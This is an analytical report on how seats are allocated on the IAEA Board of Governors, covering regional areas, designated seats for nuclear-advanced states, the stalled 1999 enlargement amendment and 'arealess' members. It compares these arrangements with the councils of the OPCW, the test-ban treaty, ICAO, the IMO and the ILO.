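A government can vote on a finding only if it has a seat on the council. Most governments get a seat through a regional group, a set of states that shares a quota of seats and usually agrees on its own candidates. At the IAEA, 22 of the Board's 35 seats are regional. The other 13 are designated seats, for states advanced in nuclear technology.

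### Areas, quotas and turns

Article VI of the IAEA Statute names eight areas. The General Conference elects five members from Latin America, four from Western Europe, four from Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from the Far East and from South East Asia and the Pacific. North America has no elected seats, but both its members, the United States and Canada, hold designated ones. The last two elected seats are known as floating seats because several areas share them. One goes to a state from the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East. The other goes to a state from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific.

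The General Conference elects 11 states every September for two-year terms, and they cannot stand for the next term. IAEA (2025) lists the states that won seats in 2025, and Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026) lists those that won in 2026. The two groups together fill the quotas exactly. The Middle East and South Asia has one of the floating seats and South East Asia and the Pacific has the other, which leaves Africa with its basic four.

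Before the vote, each group decides whose turn it is. If it puts forward only as many candidates as it has seats, which diplomats call a clean slate, the plenary has no choice to make. Turns can be a long time apart. Eastern Europe had 21 IAEA members in 1999, including Russia, which holds a designated seat. If the other 20 took equal turns in three seats, each would begin a new term about every 13 years. Some wait longer, and *Lithuania secures its seat on IAEA Board of Governors* (Hasanova, 2025) reports that Lithuania had sought a seat for nearly 20 years when it won one in 2025. Romania, which last served from 2008 to 2010, won a seat the same day, according to *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010* (Marica, 2025).

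The OPCW fills all 41 seats on its Executive Council through five regional groups. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, nine seats go to Africa, nine to Asia, five to Eastern Europe, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and ten to Western Europe and other states such as Canada and Australia. The last seat alternates between Asia and the Latin America and Caribbean group.

The table gives the number of elected seats per member state, dividing shared seats equally among the areas that can hold them. The IAEA membership figures, from September 1999, come from statistical tables in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1999), a record of the Board's debates. The OPCW figures are counts of its 193 members by UN regional group, so they may be off by one or two.

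| Body and region | Elected seats | Member states | Seats per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IAEA (1999 membership)** | **22** | **128** | **0.17** |
| Latin America | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1⅔ | 8 | 0.21 |
| Far East | 1⅓ | 7 | 0.19 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 24 | 0.17 |
| Africa | 4⅓ | 28 | 0.15 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2⅔ | 18 | 0.15 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 21 | 0.14 |
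| North America | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **OPCW (current membership)** | **41** | **193** | **0.21** |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 29 | 0.34 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7½ | 33 | 0.23 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 23 | 0.22 |
| Africa | 9 | 52 | 0.17 |
| Asia | 9½ | 56 | 0.17 |

At the OPCW, Western states have about twice as many seats per member as African or Asian states. The IAEA's elected seats seem more evenly distributed, but its designated seats favour Western Europe and North America. The IAEA figures are also out of date, because some 50 states have joined since 1999. About 20 of them are African, so Africa now has roughly one elected seat for every 11 members. Across all areas, the ratio of elected seats to members has fallen from 0.17 to about 0.12.

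### When a group cannot agree

If a regional group has more candidates than seats, the plenary chooses among them, and most of the votes come from other regions. The OPCW's Eastern European group has had too many candidates every November since 2023, because Russia kept running for a seat and its neighbours did not stand aside.

| Election | Seats | Winners | Votes for Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 3 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | Fewest of the four candidates |
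| November 2024 | 2 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | 3 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| November 2026 | 2 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

The first defeat left Russia without a seat for the first time in the organisation's history, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). The 2024 figures are from *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council* by TASS, Russia's state news agency, and Babel's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*. In 2025 there were five candidates, including Armenia. The Conference voted because the group had failed to agree on a clean slate, as Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW confirms in *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*. TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* reported Russia's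 51 votes but named only Slovakia and Slovenia as winners. Ukraine's 99 votes are reported in Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025). The latest tally is from УНН.

The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributes Russia's first defeat to its war against Ukraine and its violations of the Convention. Russia's support has since shrunk further. In 2024, 140 states voted and 40% of them chose Russia. The 2026 vote totals add up to 274. If each state could choose two candidates, at least 137 states voted, and at most about a third of them chose Russia.

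According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, complained after the 2026 vote that states with common military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council. He called the result a precedent that would weigh on the regional group. That share is enough to block decisions of substance, which take 28 of the 41 votes, but only about half of what a bloc would need to adopt one.

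Without the seat, Russia loses a vote that could matter, since the Council's 2020 decision on Syria passed with only one vote to spare. Its election losses also keep it from voting on its own case. Ukraine and others accuse Russia of using chemical weapons in the war, and the Convention's recusal rule is so narrow that Russia could have voted on the accusation as a Council member. But elections exclude an accused state only if it is unpopular enough to lose, and they would not exclude Russia from the IAEA Board, where its seat is designated rather than elected.

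### States that belong to no area

Some IAEA members, which diplomats call "arealess", have no regional group to nominate them. The secretariat does not assign states to areas, and no group has to accept an applicant. Mayhew points out that the groups also do not strictly follow geography.

In August 2023, Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 of these states, the first such list in the Agency's history according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023). According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025), these states could not compete for the Board on equal terms, nominate candidates to lead the Board or the General Conference, or join the regional consultations that shape the Agency's main decisions. Mayhew goes further and calls them ineligible for election. Kazakhstan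 evidently thought this was open to challenge, since it later threatened to nominate itself.

In September 2023 the General Conference adopted Kazakhstan's resolution on the problem by 99 votes to two, with 16 abstentions. The resolution could only encourage the groups to be flexible and endorse a Group of Friends to work on it. Under Slovenia's chairmanship, the Friends proposed an area for each of the 17 states without one: seven in South East Asia and the Pacific, four in the Middle East and South Asia, three in the Far East, two in Eastern Europe and one, Israel, in Western Europe. In November 2024, under Argentina's chairmanship, they proposed that a group that left an application unanswered should give up one nomination, once, so that a state without an area could have the seat. Neither proposal has made much progress.

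Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Nepal have each joined a regional group since 2023, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts*. Twelve states still belonged to no regional group in September 2026: Fiji, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga, Vanuatu, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Israel.

A group that admits a newcomer gets no extra seat, so its existing members wait longer for their turns. This gives them a reason to refuse even an applicant they have nothing against.

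### Kazakhstan's candidacy

Kazakhstan told the General Conference in 2021 that it had been trying to join a regional group for 30 years. It had been negotiating with the Far East group since 2009. In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (IAEA, 2025), it said that China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam had supported its bid in writing. The Philippine foreign minister had expressed support in 2021, but nothing had followed. Kazakhstan had formally applied in May 2024 and had heard only that the group was still evaluating the application.

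Kazakhstan complained mainly about South Korea. The two countries' presidents had signed statements in 2021 and 2024 supporting Kazakhstan's accession, but the 2024 statement added the condition that this "does not affect its status in the IAEA Board of Governors", meaning South Korea's status. Kazakhstan accused South Korea of persistently failing to keep its written commitments, and pointed out that Kazakhstan had backed South Korea to preside over the 2024 General Conference.

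The wait between terms helps explain South Korea's caution. China and Japan hold designated seats, so the group's other five members shared one elected seat and one in three terms of a floating seat. If they took equal turns, each would begin a term every seven and a half years. Adding a sixth member to the rotation would lengthen the interval to nine years.

Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan announced that it would stand for the Far East seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. Some governments feared that the contest would disrupt the whole meeting. After talks on the plenary floor, the group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan through a silence procedure, provided that nobody objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for its admission to be decided separately from Kyrgyzstan's. Mayhew suggests that it may have wanted any objector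 to have to reject Kazakhstan specifically and fairly publicly.

The Philippines took the seat on 19 September, and on 21 November the Board heard that Kazakhstan had joined the group. Kyrgyzstan is still outside the group. Kazakhstan had spent years collecting statements of support, but it got in only when it threatened to force a vote in the plenary. This suggests that a group's control over its seats depends partly on no state forcing a vote. Palau or Tonga would probably find it harder to make the same threat credibly.

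### Where to put Israel

Israel's geographical area is the Middle East and South Asia, where the Arab states have long refused to accept it. Kuwait set out their position in July 1998, during negotiations over enlarging the Board. The Arab Group could accept "any solution" that did not bring Israel into that area before "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace in the Middle East". It also wanted each area to decide its own membership, but said its reservation about Israel should not hold up the enlargement.

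Israel has based its case on the equality of states. In 1995 it submitted a draft resolution on the composition of the groups, but the General Conference did not adopt it. The following year the Conference's president read out an agreed statement that sovereign equality required every member to belong to one of the areas. Iran and Pakistan objected that the statement was in substance Israel's draft, although it did not name Israel. Morocco defended the statement, but its ambassador noted that the African group had excluded South Africa during apartheid and welcomed it back afterwards, and called this "a fine example" for Israel in its relations with its neighbours.

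The two positions are at least partly compatible. In 1998 the Arab Group objected to Israel's joining one particular area, and placing Israel in Western Europe, as the Friends proposed, would avoid that objection. Israel already belongs to the Western group at the UN. But the Western European group would have to agree, and its members would then have to share their turns on the Board with another state.

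### From 23 seats to 35

Governments have disputed the allocation of Board seats since the Agency was founded. In 1956 Israel said of an early draft of the Statute that no major international organisation chose its governing body by so tortuous a method. The first Board had 23 members, ten of them elected. African governments believed that the negotiators had informally promised two of the elected seats to Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area. Egypt won one in 1957, but Morocco failed to win the other.

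In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment that added two elected seats to the Board and guaranteed Africa and the Middle East three. At the same meeting it once again elected no African state, which India called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap proposed by Britain, Ghana and Tunisia sat with the Board as non-voting observers until the amendment came into force in February 1963. The Soviet Union had wanted to divide the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries because it thought the West had an automatic majority.

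The second enlargement followed the NPT, which gave the Agency far more inspecting to do. A committee of the whole Board considered eight rival proposals and could not agree, so in 1970 the Board sent five texts to the General Conference without recommending any. The Conference adopted the Western-backed text by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. It came into force in June 1973, gave Africa an area of its own and raised the Board to 34 members. A designated seat for China brought the total to 35 in 1984, after the Board had recommended the change without discussion.

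The elected seats were much harder to agree on. In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed adding five, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa then had 23% of the Agency's members and 15% of the Board's seats. Pakistan calculated that states in the two areas waited more than nine years between terms, while those in other areas waited under six on average. Britain doubted that a bigger Board would stay efficient. The United States and Canada opposed another part of the proposal, which would have let elected members stand again immediately. In 1988 a working group tested six formulas, based on factors such as population, nuclear power and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough.

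### The 1999 amendment

Japan proposed the text that finally succeeded. By September 1999 most of the Board wanted eight more seats, while the European Union, which had originally wanted none, would accept more than six only on certain conditions. In the final dispute, the only obstacle at one stage was a single floating seat that six areas were to share. South Africa's ambassador said it would be a pity to get bogged down over a sixth of a seat, and Australia's replied that no group was offering to give up its sixth.

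The General Conference approved the amendment on 1 October 1999. It would expand the Board from 35 members to 43, raising the number of designated seats from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25. A Moroccan draft with the same totals would have given about two seats each to Eastern Europe and to the Middle East and South Asia, and between one and two to Africa.

Two conditions must be met before the Board can grow:

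- Two-thirds of all IAEA members must accept the amendment, as with any change to the Statute.
- The Board must adopt, and the General Conference confirm, a list that places every member in one of the eight areas. Each body needs 90% of those present and voting.

Slovenia, which held the Board's chair, proposed a 90% threshold in place of two-thirds and a requirement that any later change to the list have consensus within the areas affected. These safeguards largely gave the Arab states what they had asked for. If all 35 governors vote, the list needs 32 votes, so any four governors can defeat it. The 2025–26 Board included four Arab states (Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia). The Agency's 20 or so Arab members could also block a list on their own in the General Conference. A state that joined the Agency after the list was in place would presumably need the consent of every member of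 its area, so some new members could be left without an area.

### Fifty acceptances short

The first condition is far from being met. The next table combines the dated list of acceptances in the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) with the two later entries, Niger (December 2025) and Senegal (April 2026), in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*.

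| Date | Acceptances | Needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 47 | 96 | 49 |
| July 2025 | 68 | 120 | 52 |
| April 2026 | 70 | At least 120 | At least 50 |

The shortfall in acceptances has not shrunk because the Agency has kept gaining members, and every three new members raise the requirement by two. Between 2007 and 2025, the number of acceptances needed rose by 24, while the number received rose by only 21.

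Most of the acceptances came early, with 41 by the end of 2004 and 60 by July 2017. The total has since risen by little more than one a year. Even if no other state joined the Agency, the 50 still needed would take about 44 years at this pace. The earlier enlargements took 16 months and 32 months to come into force. Seventy acceptances would have been enough in 1973, when the Agency had 103 members.

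All 27 members of the European Union have accepted the amendment, although the EU had been reluctant to enlarge the Board at all, but only ten African states have. Of the five governments that started the campaign in 1977, Libya and Pakistan have accepted it, while Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not. Nine of the 12 member states that have not been assigned to an area have not accepted it either, although the amendment cannot take effect until every member has an area.

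Governments have probably delayed more from a lack of urgency than from opposition. Acceptance usually means taking a technical text through a cabinet or parliament, and a government that may sit on the Board once in 15 years has little reason to hurry. The Agency has tried to help with legislative advice, bilateral meetings and a leaflet from IAEA lawyers. The United States, Russia, China, India and Australia, which all hold designated seats, have not set an example by accepting the amendment themselves.

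### Whether to keep the 1999 text

Members disagree about whether the amendment is still worth pursuing. Kazakhstan, the Group of Friends and most states not assigned to an area want to bring it into force. Several governments supported doing so when the Board discussed the matter after Kazakhstan's admission. The United States has also defended the 1999 resolution as the proper way to change the Board's composition, but its argument is weakened because it has not accepted the amendment.

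Others call the text outdated. Since 2015 Iran has criticised the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states, and it wants to rethink the Board's whole structure. The amendment would do little to satisfy Iran, because five of the eight new seats would be designated. Argentina's governor said in the final week of the 1999 talks that the areas themselves belonged to a world that no longer existed.

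The critics are right that the Board now has seats for a smaller share of the Agency's members. The share was 27% in 1999 and is about 19% now. Expanding the Board to 43 seats would raise it to only 24%, and restoring the 1999 share would take about 49 seats.

A new amendment would still be unlikely to succeed. It would start with no acceptances and again need two-thirds of the members to accept it, and the members took 22 years to agree on the last one. If they did reopen the text, the most useful change would be to drop the requirement for a list that places every member in a regional group. Groups would find it easier to admit newcomers if they had more seats to share, but the requirement prevents them from getting more seats until every newcomer has a place.

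Individual admissions have so far achieved more than the amendment. Five states have joined groups since 2023 without any change to the Statute. The full list looks much further off. When Mayhew asked a number of governments whether a draft of it existed, some said that even the existence of a draft would be too sensitive to discuss, and others said that there were several.

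## Seats reserved for technologically advanced states

Each June the outgoing IAEA Board fills the other 13 seats, without an election, by choosing the states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology. Most of these states have held their seats for decades.

### How the Board chooses

Under Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board first designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", counting the production of source materials such as uranium. It then designates the most advanced member in each area that contains none of those ten. There are currently 13 designated members, so three areas have no member among the first ten.

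The Board must finish designating members at least 60 days before the General Conference opens in September. The Conference receives the list but does not vote on it. Designated members serve for one year, and the Board can designate them again any number of times, whereas an elected member must give up its elected seat after two years.

The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025), the Board's notice to the Conference that year, lists 13 states without giving reasons. Daily Trust's *West Africa* (2026), a Nigerian newspaper report, names all 35 members for 2026–27, and removing the 22 elected states leaves the 13 that hold the reserved seats. The table compares both lists with the ten states that the first Board included as most advanced.

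| Area | 1957 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | Canada, United States | Canada, United States |
| Western Europe | Britain, France | Britain, France, Germany, Netherlands | Britain, France, Germany, Italy |
| Eastern Europe | Soviet Union | Russia | Russia |
| Latin America | Brazil | Brazil | Argentina |
| Africa | South Africa | South Africa | South Africa |
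| Middle East and South Asia | India | India | India |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Australia | Australia |
| Far East | Japan | China, Japan | China, Japan |

Nine of the ten states in the 1957 column hold designated seats today, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor. The tenth, Brazil, holds an elected seat on the Board.

Mayhew notes that only the first Board said which states it had chosen at which step, but the rule makes this fairly easy to work out for later Boards. The second step applies only to areas with no state among the leading ten, so an area with two or more designated members must have received all of them in the first step. North America, Western Europe and the Far East received eight seats this way. Russia and India presumably complete the ten, and the other three areas get one seat each from the second step.

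On this reading, the Board ranked the Netherlands among the world's ten most advanced nuclear states in 2025 and Italy in 2026, although Italy closed its last nuclear power stations in 1990. South Korea, about the fifth-largest producer of nuclear electricity, has no designated seat and must wait its turn for an elected one.

### Places that change hands

Western Europe's fourth designated seat has had three holders in three years. Belgium was on the Board in 2024–25, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA elects new members to its Board of Governors* (2024). It must have held a designated seat, because it won an elected seat in September 2025 and a state cannot serve consecutive elected terms. The Netherlands took the designated seat in 2025 and Italy in 2026. Italy had just finished an elected term, but the ban on consecutive terms does not stop a state from moving between the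 two kinds of seat.

Argentina and Brazil use the same freedom to alternate between the designated seat and an elected one. Argentina won an elected seat in 2024 while Brazil held the designated one, and they swapped in September 2026. Mayhew's lists of earlier Boards show Brazil in the designated seat in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973, with the other state in an elected seat each time. If they also alternated in the years between, both have long had a seat, and the rest of Latin America has shared one fewer elected seat than its quota suggests.

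The Statute does not provide for states to take turns in these seats. Governments seem to have agreed the swaps privately, and the Board then records the result as a judgement about technology. The practice is sensible enough for Argentina and Brazil, whose nuclear industries have broadly similar standing, because the Board would offend one of them if it actually ranked them every June.

### The bargain of 1955 and 1956

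The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency expected it to collect nuclear material from its members and distribute the material for peaceful use, which gave suppliers a strong claim to seats on its Board. The first American draft, in 1955, proposed a Board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five to other principal producers and contributors of material, and six to elected members.

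Belgium, which then controlled the uranium mines of the Congo, argued that producers, "without whom there would be no Agency", should have seats by right. Egypt answered that states claiming technical superiority should have to prove it. Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, they would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it.

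The 12 governments that negotiated the final text settled on 23 seats. Ten went to the most advanced states, five of them chosen worldwide and five from areas that would otherwise have had none. Another ten were filled by election. The remaining three formed a separate category for suppliers. Two of these rotated among four uranium producers, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and the third went to a provider of technical assistance, at first Sweden. No supplier could serve two years in a row in this category. At the conference that adopted the Statute, the Philippines proposed filling all three supplier seats by election, but did not press for a vote, to avoid endangering the Agency's creation.

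Eleven of the 12 states that negotiated the rule received designated seats on the first Board, and the Statute named the twelfth, Belgium, among the producers that would take turns holding a seat. Japan and Sweden were the only other states to receive designated seats. India, which had suggested dividing the world into eight areas, entered the Board as the most advanced state in South Asia and has benefited ever since from the arrangement it criticised.

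The supplier category disappeared in 1973, when the Board's second enlargement took effect. By then the Agency had not become the large distributor of nuclear material that its founders had imagined, so the original reason for rewarding suppliers had mostly gone. The reference to source materials remained in the main rule and probably helps Australia, which mines uranium but has no nuclear power stations. The Board has not applied this criterion consistently. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, has never had a designated seat. Niger complained in 1977 that it would be "absurd" if the regions with the principal uranium producers could not make themselves heard.

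### A tenth place for China

Until 1984 the first step covered nine states. When China joined the Agency that year, the Board changed "nine" to "ten" rather than give China one of the nine places, which might have meant an existing holder lost its seat.

A memorandum explaining the change is dated 1 June 1984. The Board recommended the change a week later, and the General Conference approved it on 27 September. By then, governments had been arguing about the elected seats for seven years without result. Unlike China's seat, which took nothing from any other state, additional elected seats for Africa and Asia would have reduced the weight of every other area. Canada then questioned whether it was proper to return to the elected seats so soon after creating a new designated one.

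The change came into force only on 28 December 1989, according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1990), but China had been on the Board since 1984. The old wording allowed this. If the Board stopped counting India among the leading nine, China could take that place. India's area would then have nobody among the nine, so India would keep a seat as its most advanced member. Whether or not the Board reasoned this way, it could raise the total from 12 to 13 without an amendment by moving one state from the first step to the second.

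### Attempts to define "advanced"

Governments have tried several times to replace the Board's judgement with a measurement. In 1969 Belgium wanted to count installed nuclear power capacity and work on the fuel cycle, the chain from mining and enriching uranium to handling used fuel. In 1982 Spain proposed awarding designated seats based on generating capacity alone, using Agency-verified figures. Spain expected 20 states to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987.

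Generating capacity is easy to check, but it doesn't measure research, uranium mining or the ability to enrich uranium. Using it also predictably favored some regions. Spain's later version reserved seven of 20 designated seats for Western Europe, and a rival Italian plan reserved seven of 17. Argentina, which would have gained little from either plan, suggested 15 designated seats and fewer areas.

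The 1988 working group tested six formulas, three of which measured nuclear activity: power generation, research capability and the production of source materials. The group wanted to divide the whole Board fairly, so defining "advanced" was only part of its work. It ended by stressing "the futility of adopting any single factor".

An expert group then spent 1995 to 1997 on designation specifically. It won fairly broad support for a list of criteria but could not agree how much each should count. A small invented example shows why the weights were the hard part. Two states compete for one seat. The first scores nine out of ten for power generation and two for uranium production, and the second scores three and nine. If w is the weight on power generation and 1 − w the weight on uranium, the first state wins when

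9w + 2(1 − w) > 3w + 9(1 − w)

which means when w is above 7/13, or about 54%. Any government can do this sum before the negotiation starts. Agreeing on indicators commits nobody to a result, because each state can still hope for favourable weights. Once the weights are fixed, so are the names.

In April 1997 the Board's chair tried to get around the problem by offering the indicators as non-binding guidelines. They were part of a package that would also have enlarged the Board to 41 members and ended the worldwide category, so that every designated seat belonged to an area. African states and Morocco put forward competing plans, and the package failed. The 1999 amendment would raise the number of designated seats to 18, but governments have not attempted a comparable study of the criteria since.

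### What an undefined criterion allows

The vagueness helps the Board rotate seats among neighbouring states, admit newcomers and keep useful members whose industries have shrunk. Germany, for example, shut down its last power reactors in 2023 and still has its seat. A published ranking would need updating every year, and each update could remove a government that the Agency needs for other reasons.

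Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether Italy has its seat because of its technology or because its turn had come. States are not scored, so South Korea has no score to challenge. In 1956, Egypt demanded that claimants prove their status, but the demand has gone unanswered for 70 years.

These choices also disadvantage other states. If the Board designated South Korea, the rest of the Far East group would wait less time for an elected seat, and South Korea would have had less reason to be cautious about admitting Kazakhstan. But the ten worldwide places are full, so the Board would have to take one from another state. The obvious choice seems to be the fourth Western European place, and the several governments that take turns in it would presumably object.

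### Capability seats inside regional quotas

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties also favour technically capable states, but they do so within each region's quota and leave the final choice to the plenary.

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, 16 of the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council should go to the states with the "most significant national chemical industry in the region", according to internationally reported and published data. These are five of the Western group's ten seats, four of Asia's nine, three of Africa's nine, three of Latin America and the Caribbean's seven, and one of Eastern Europe's five. The treaty allows exceptions because the requirement applies only "as a rule", and each group may also take other regional factors into account.

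The test-ban treaty reserves at least a third of each region's seats. Its six regions have ten, ten, nine, eight, seven and seven seats, so the minimum, rounded up within each region, is 20 of 51. Regions fill these seats based on nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty, as shown by international data, and on any or all of three further indicators: the number of monitoring stations a state hosts, its expertise in monitoring technology, and its contribution to the budget. Each region decides the order of priority among the indicators. This let the drafters, who finished in 1996, avoid the argument about weights that the IAEA's experts were still having.

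The treaty also protects states with no special capability, through a rule that has no equivalent at the IAEA. One seat in each region goes to the member that has gone longest without serving, with ties broken by English alphabetical order. A small state can therefore count on serving eventually without persuading anyone.

| | IAEA Board | OPCW Council | Test-ban Council (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
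| Reserved seats | 13 of 35 (37%) | 16 of 41 (39%) | At least 20 of 51 (39%) |
| Measure | "Most advanced", undefined | Size of chemical industry | Nuclear capability, with three optional indicators |
| Who proposes the holders | Outgoing Board | Regional group | Regional group |
| Who decides | Outgoing Board | Conference | Conference |

The shares are almost the same, but their effect depends on the voting rule. At the OPCW, a decision of substance takes 28 votes, so any 14 members can block it, and the 16 industrial states could do so together. On the test-ban Council, 18 members can block an ordinary decision of substance, and the capable states would have at least 20 seats. An on-site inspection takes only 30 votes, so they would need 22 seats to block one. The IAEA's 13 designated members cannot block a finding if every other Board member votes for it, but they could block the budget,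 which takes two-thirds of the votes cast.

The technologically advanced states are unlikely to vote as a bloc, because they include each other's main rivals. In September 2026, Russia and China, both designated members, cast two of the three votes against referring Iran to the Security Council. The industrial countries have been less united than India assumed in 1956, when it feared that a few of them would dominate the Board.

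The OPCW's record suggests that an industry seat is much less secure than a designated one. Russia almost certainly has the largest chemical industry in the Eastern European group, yet it lost all four of the group's annual elections from November 2023 to November 2026. The test-ban treaty is not in force, so nobody yet knows how its regions would use their discretion.

### Expertise and cooperation

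The best argument for reserved seats is that the Agency needs the states that hold the technology. They supply specialists, equipment and much of the money, and an agreement that excluded them from its main decisions might lose their support. Their long service also gives the Board some continuity, since an elected governor may arrive in the middle of a case that began 20 years earlier and leave before it ends.

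The argument from expertise is weaker than it looks, because the secretariat does the technical assessment and the governors are mostly diplomats acting on instructions. A state without a large nuclear industry can still employ a few people who understand inspection reports. Expertise would also be a reason to include South Korea. The argument from cooperation is stronger, especially for the United States, Russia and China, but it hardly explains why a fourth Western European state needs a permanent seat.

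A further difficulty is that six of the 13 designated members help to judge breaches of obligations that they do not have themselves. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and India never joined the treaty, so none of the six has to place all its nuclear material under NPT safeguards. They have narrower agreements with the Agency.

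### Self-perpetuating membership

Designated members take part in the decision to renew their own seats. Elected members can also help to designate themselves. Argentina and Italy, for example, were on the Board that designated them in June 2026. The Statute requires no recusal in either case. During the 1969 negotiations, the United States described the designated states as "11 de facto permanent members". The Philippines said in 1988 that such a distinction between members "could not be justified", and that the small group that negotiated the Statute "had seen the matter differently".

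Nuclear industries take decades to build, so even an honest ranking would produce many of the same names each year, and long tenure does not prove favouritism. The United States, Russia, China and France would be on almost any list. The choice among the Netherlands, Italy and South Korea for the last of the ten places is a better test of favouritism, but the Board has given no reasons for it. Even without fixed weights, publishing the indicators and each candidate's figures would at least oblige the Board to explain an odd choice.

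### South Africa and Russia

Article VI.A.1 does not mention a state's conduct, an omission that first caused serious trouble over apartheid. The IAEA General Conference resolution *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976) expressed deep concern at South Africa's "persistent and flagrant violation" of the UN Charter's principles. South Africa replied the same day, in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), that the Board's mandate was "absolutely clear" and required it to choose the most advanced states.

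In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt for Africa's seat instead of South Africa. This was hard to defend on technical grounds, because South Africa mined and enriched uranium and had begun building the continent's first nuclear power station, while Egypt had only a small research reactor. The criterion for the seat was undefined, so the Board could punish South Africa without suspending it or amending the Statute, but only by presenting the decision as a technical one. South Africa returned to the seat after apartheid ended.

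The European Union did not try to repeat this with Russia. In June 2026, after the Board had designated Russia for another year, the EU called it "unacceptable" that a designated member continued to violate the sovereignty of another member of the Agency, meaning Ukraine. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) argues that all members must respect the principles of the UN Charter, and designated members even more so. But it acknowledges that the decision was based on Article VI.A.1 and asks only that members comply with the Statute and the relevant resolutions. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025), on the previous year's designations, opens in almost the same words.

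The Board could in principle leave Russia out by a simple majority. It would first have to exclude Russia from the ten most advanced states. Eastern Europe would then have no state among the ten, so the Board would also have to declare another state in the region more advanced than Russia. Ukraine has a large nuclear industry, but few people would accept that it is more advanced than Russia. France, Germany and whichever neighbour holds the fourth place also depend on the convention that the Board does not reopen these seats. This is probably one reason the EU protested without forcing a vote.

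Another argument for keeping Russia on the Board is that Russian forces control the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, where the Agency's staff need Russia's consent to work. It is less clear that they need Russia to have a seat. Russia remained in the OPCW and ICAO after it lost its seat on their councils, so a powerful state will not necessarily leave an organisation when it loses its seat.

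## Seats by economic role in aviation, shipping and labour bodies

The IAEA's plenary has no say over who holds the designated seats. The councils of ICAO, the IMO and the ILO also reserve some seats for states with a particular economic role, such as large shipping nations. ICAO and the IMO fill these seats by a vote of all their members, so a state with one of the world's largest aviation industries can still lose. The ILO's ten members "of chief industrial importance" take their seats without an election.

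### The categories in force

| Body | Category | Seats | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Council | Chief importance in air transport | 11 | Assembly |
| | Largest contribution to air navigation facilities | 12 | Assembly |
| | Representation of all major geographical areas | 13 | Assembly |
| IMO Council | Largest interest in providing international shipping services | 10 | Assembly |
| | Largest interest in international seaborne trade | 10 | Assembly |
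| | Special interests in maritime transport or navigation, with all major areas represented | 20 | Assembly |
| ILO Governing Body (governments only) | Chief industrial importance | 10 | Governing Body |
| | Other governments | 18 | Government delegates, except those of the ten |

The Assembly set the ICAO figures in September 2025 for a Council of 36 seats. The Council has had 40 seats since June 2026. The Assembly redivides the seats before each regular election. When the Council had 21 seats, they were divided eight, seven and six, according to ICAO. From then to 2025, the share for the leading air transport states fell from 38% to 31%, and the geographic share rose from 29% to 36%.

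Under ICAO's election rules, the Assembly fills the categories one after another by secret ballot. A state that loses in the first category automatically becomes a candidate in the second unless it declines, and it can enter the third as well. Each state can mark as many names as there are seats. A candidate needs votes from more than half the states voting, even if it is unopposed, so leaving its name unmarked counts against it.

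The aviation and shipping conventions do not define how to measure "importance" or "interest", and the seat categories only loosely match states' economic weight. For example, the United Arab Emirates, whose Dubai airport handles more international passengers than almost any other, won a geographic seat in 2025.

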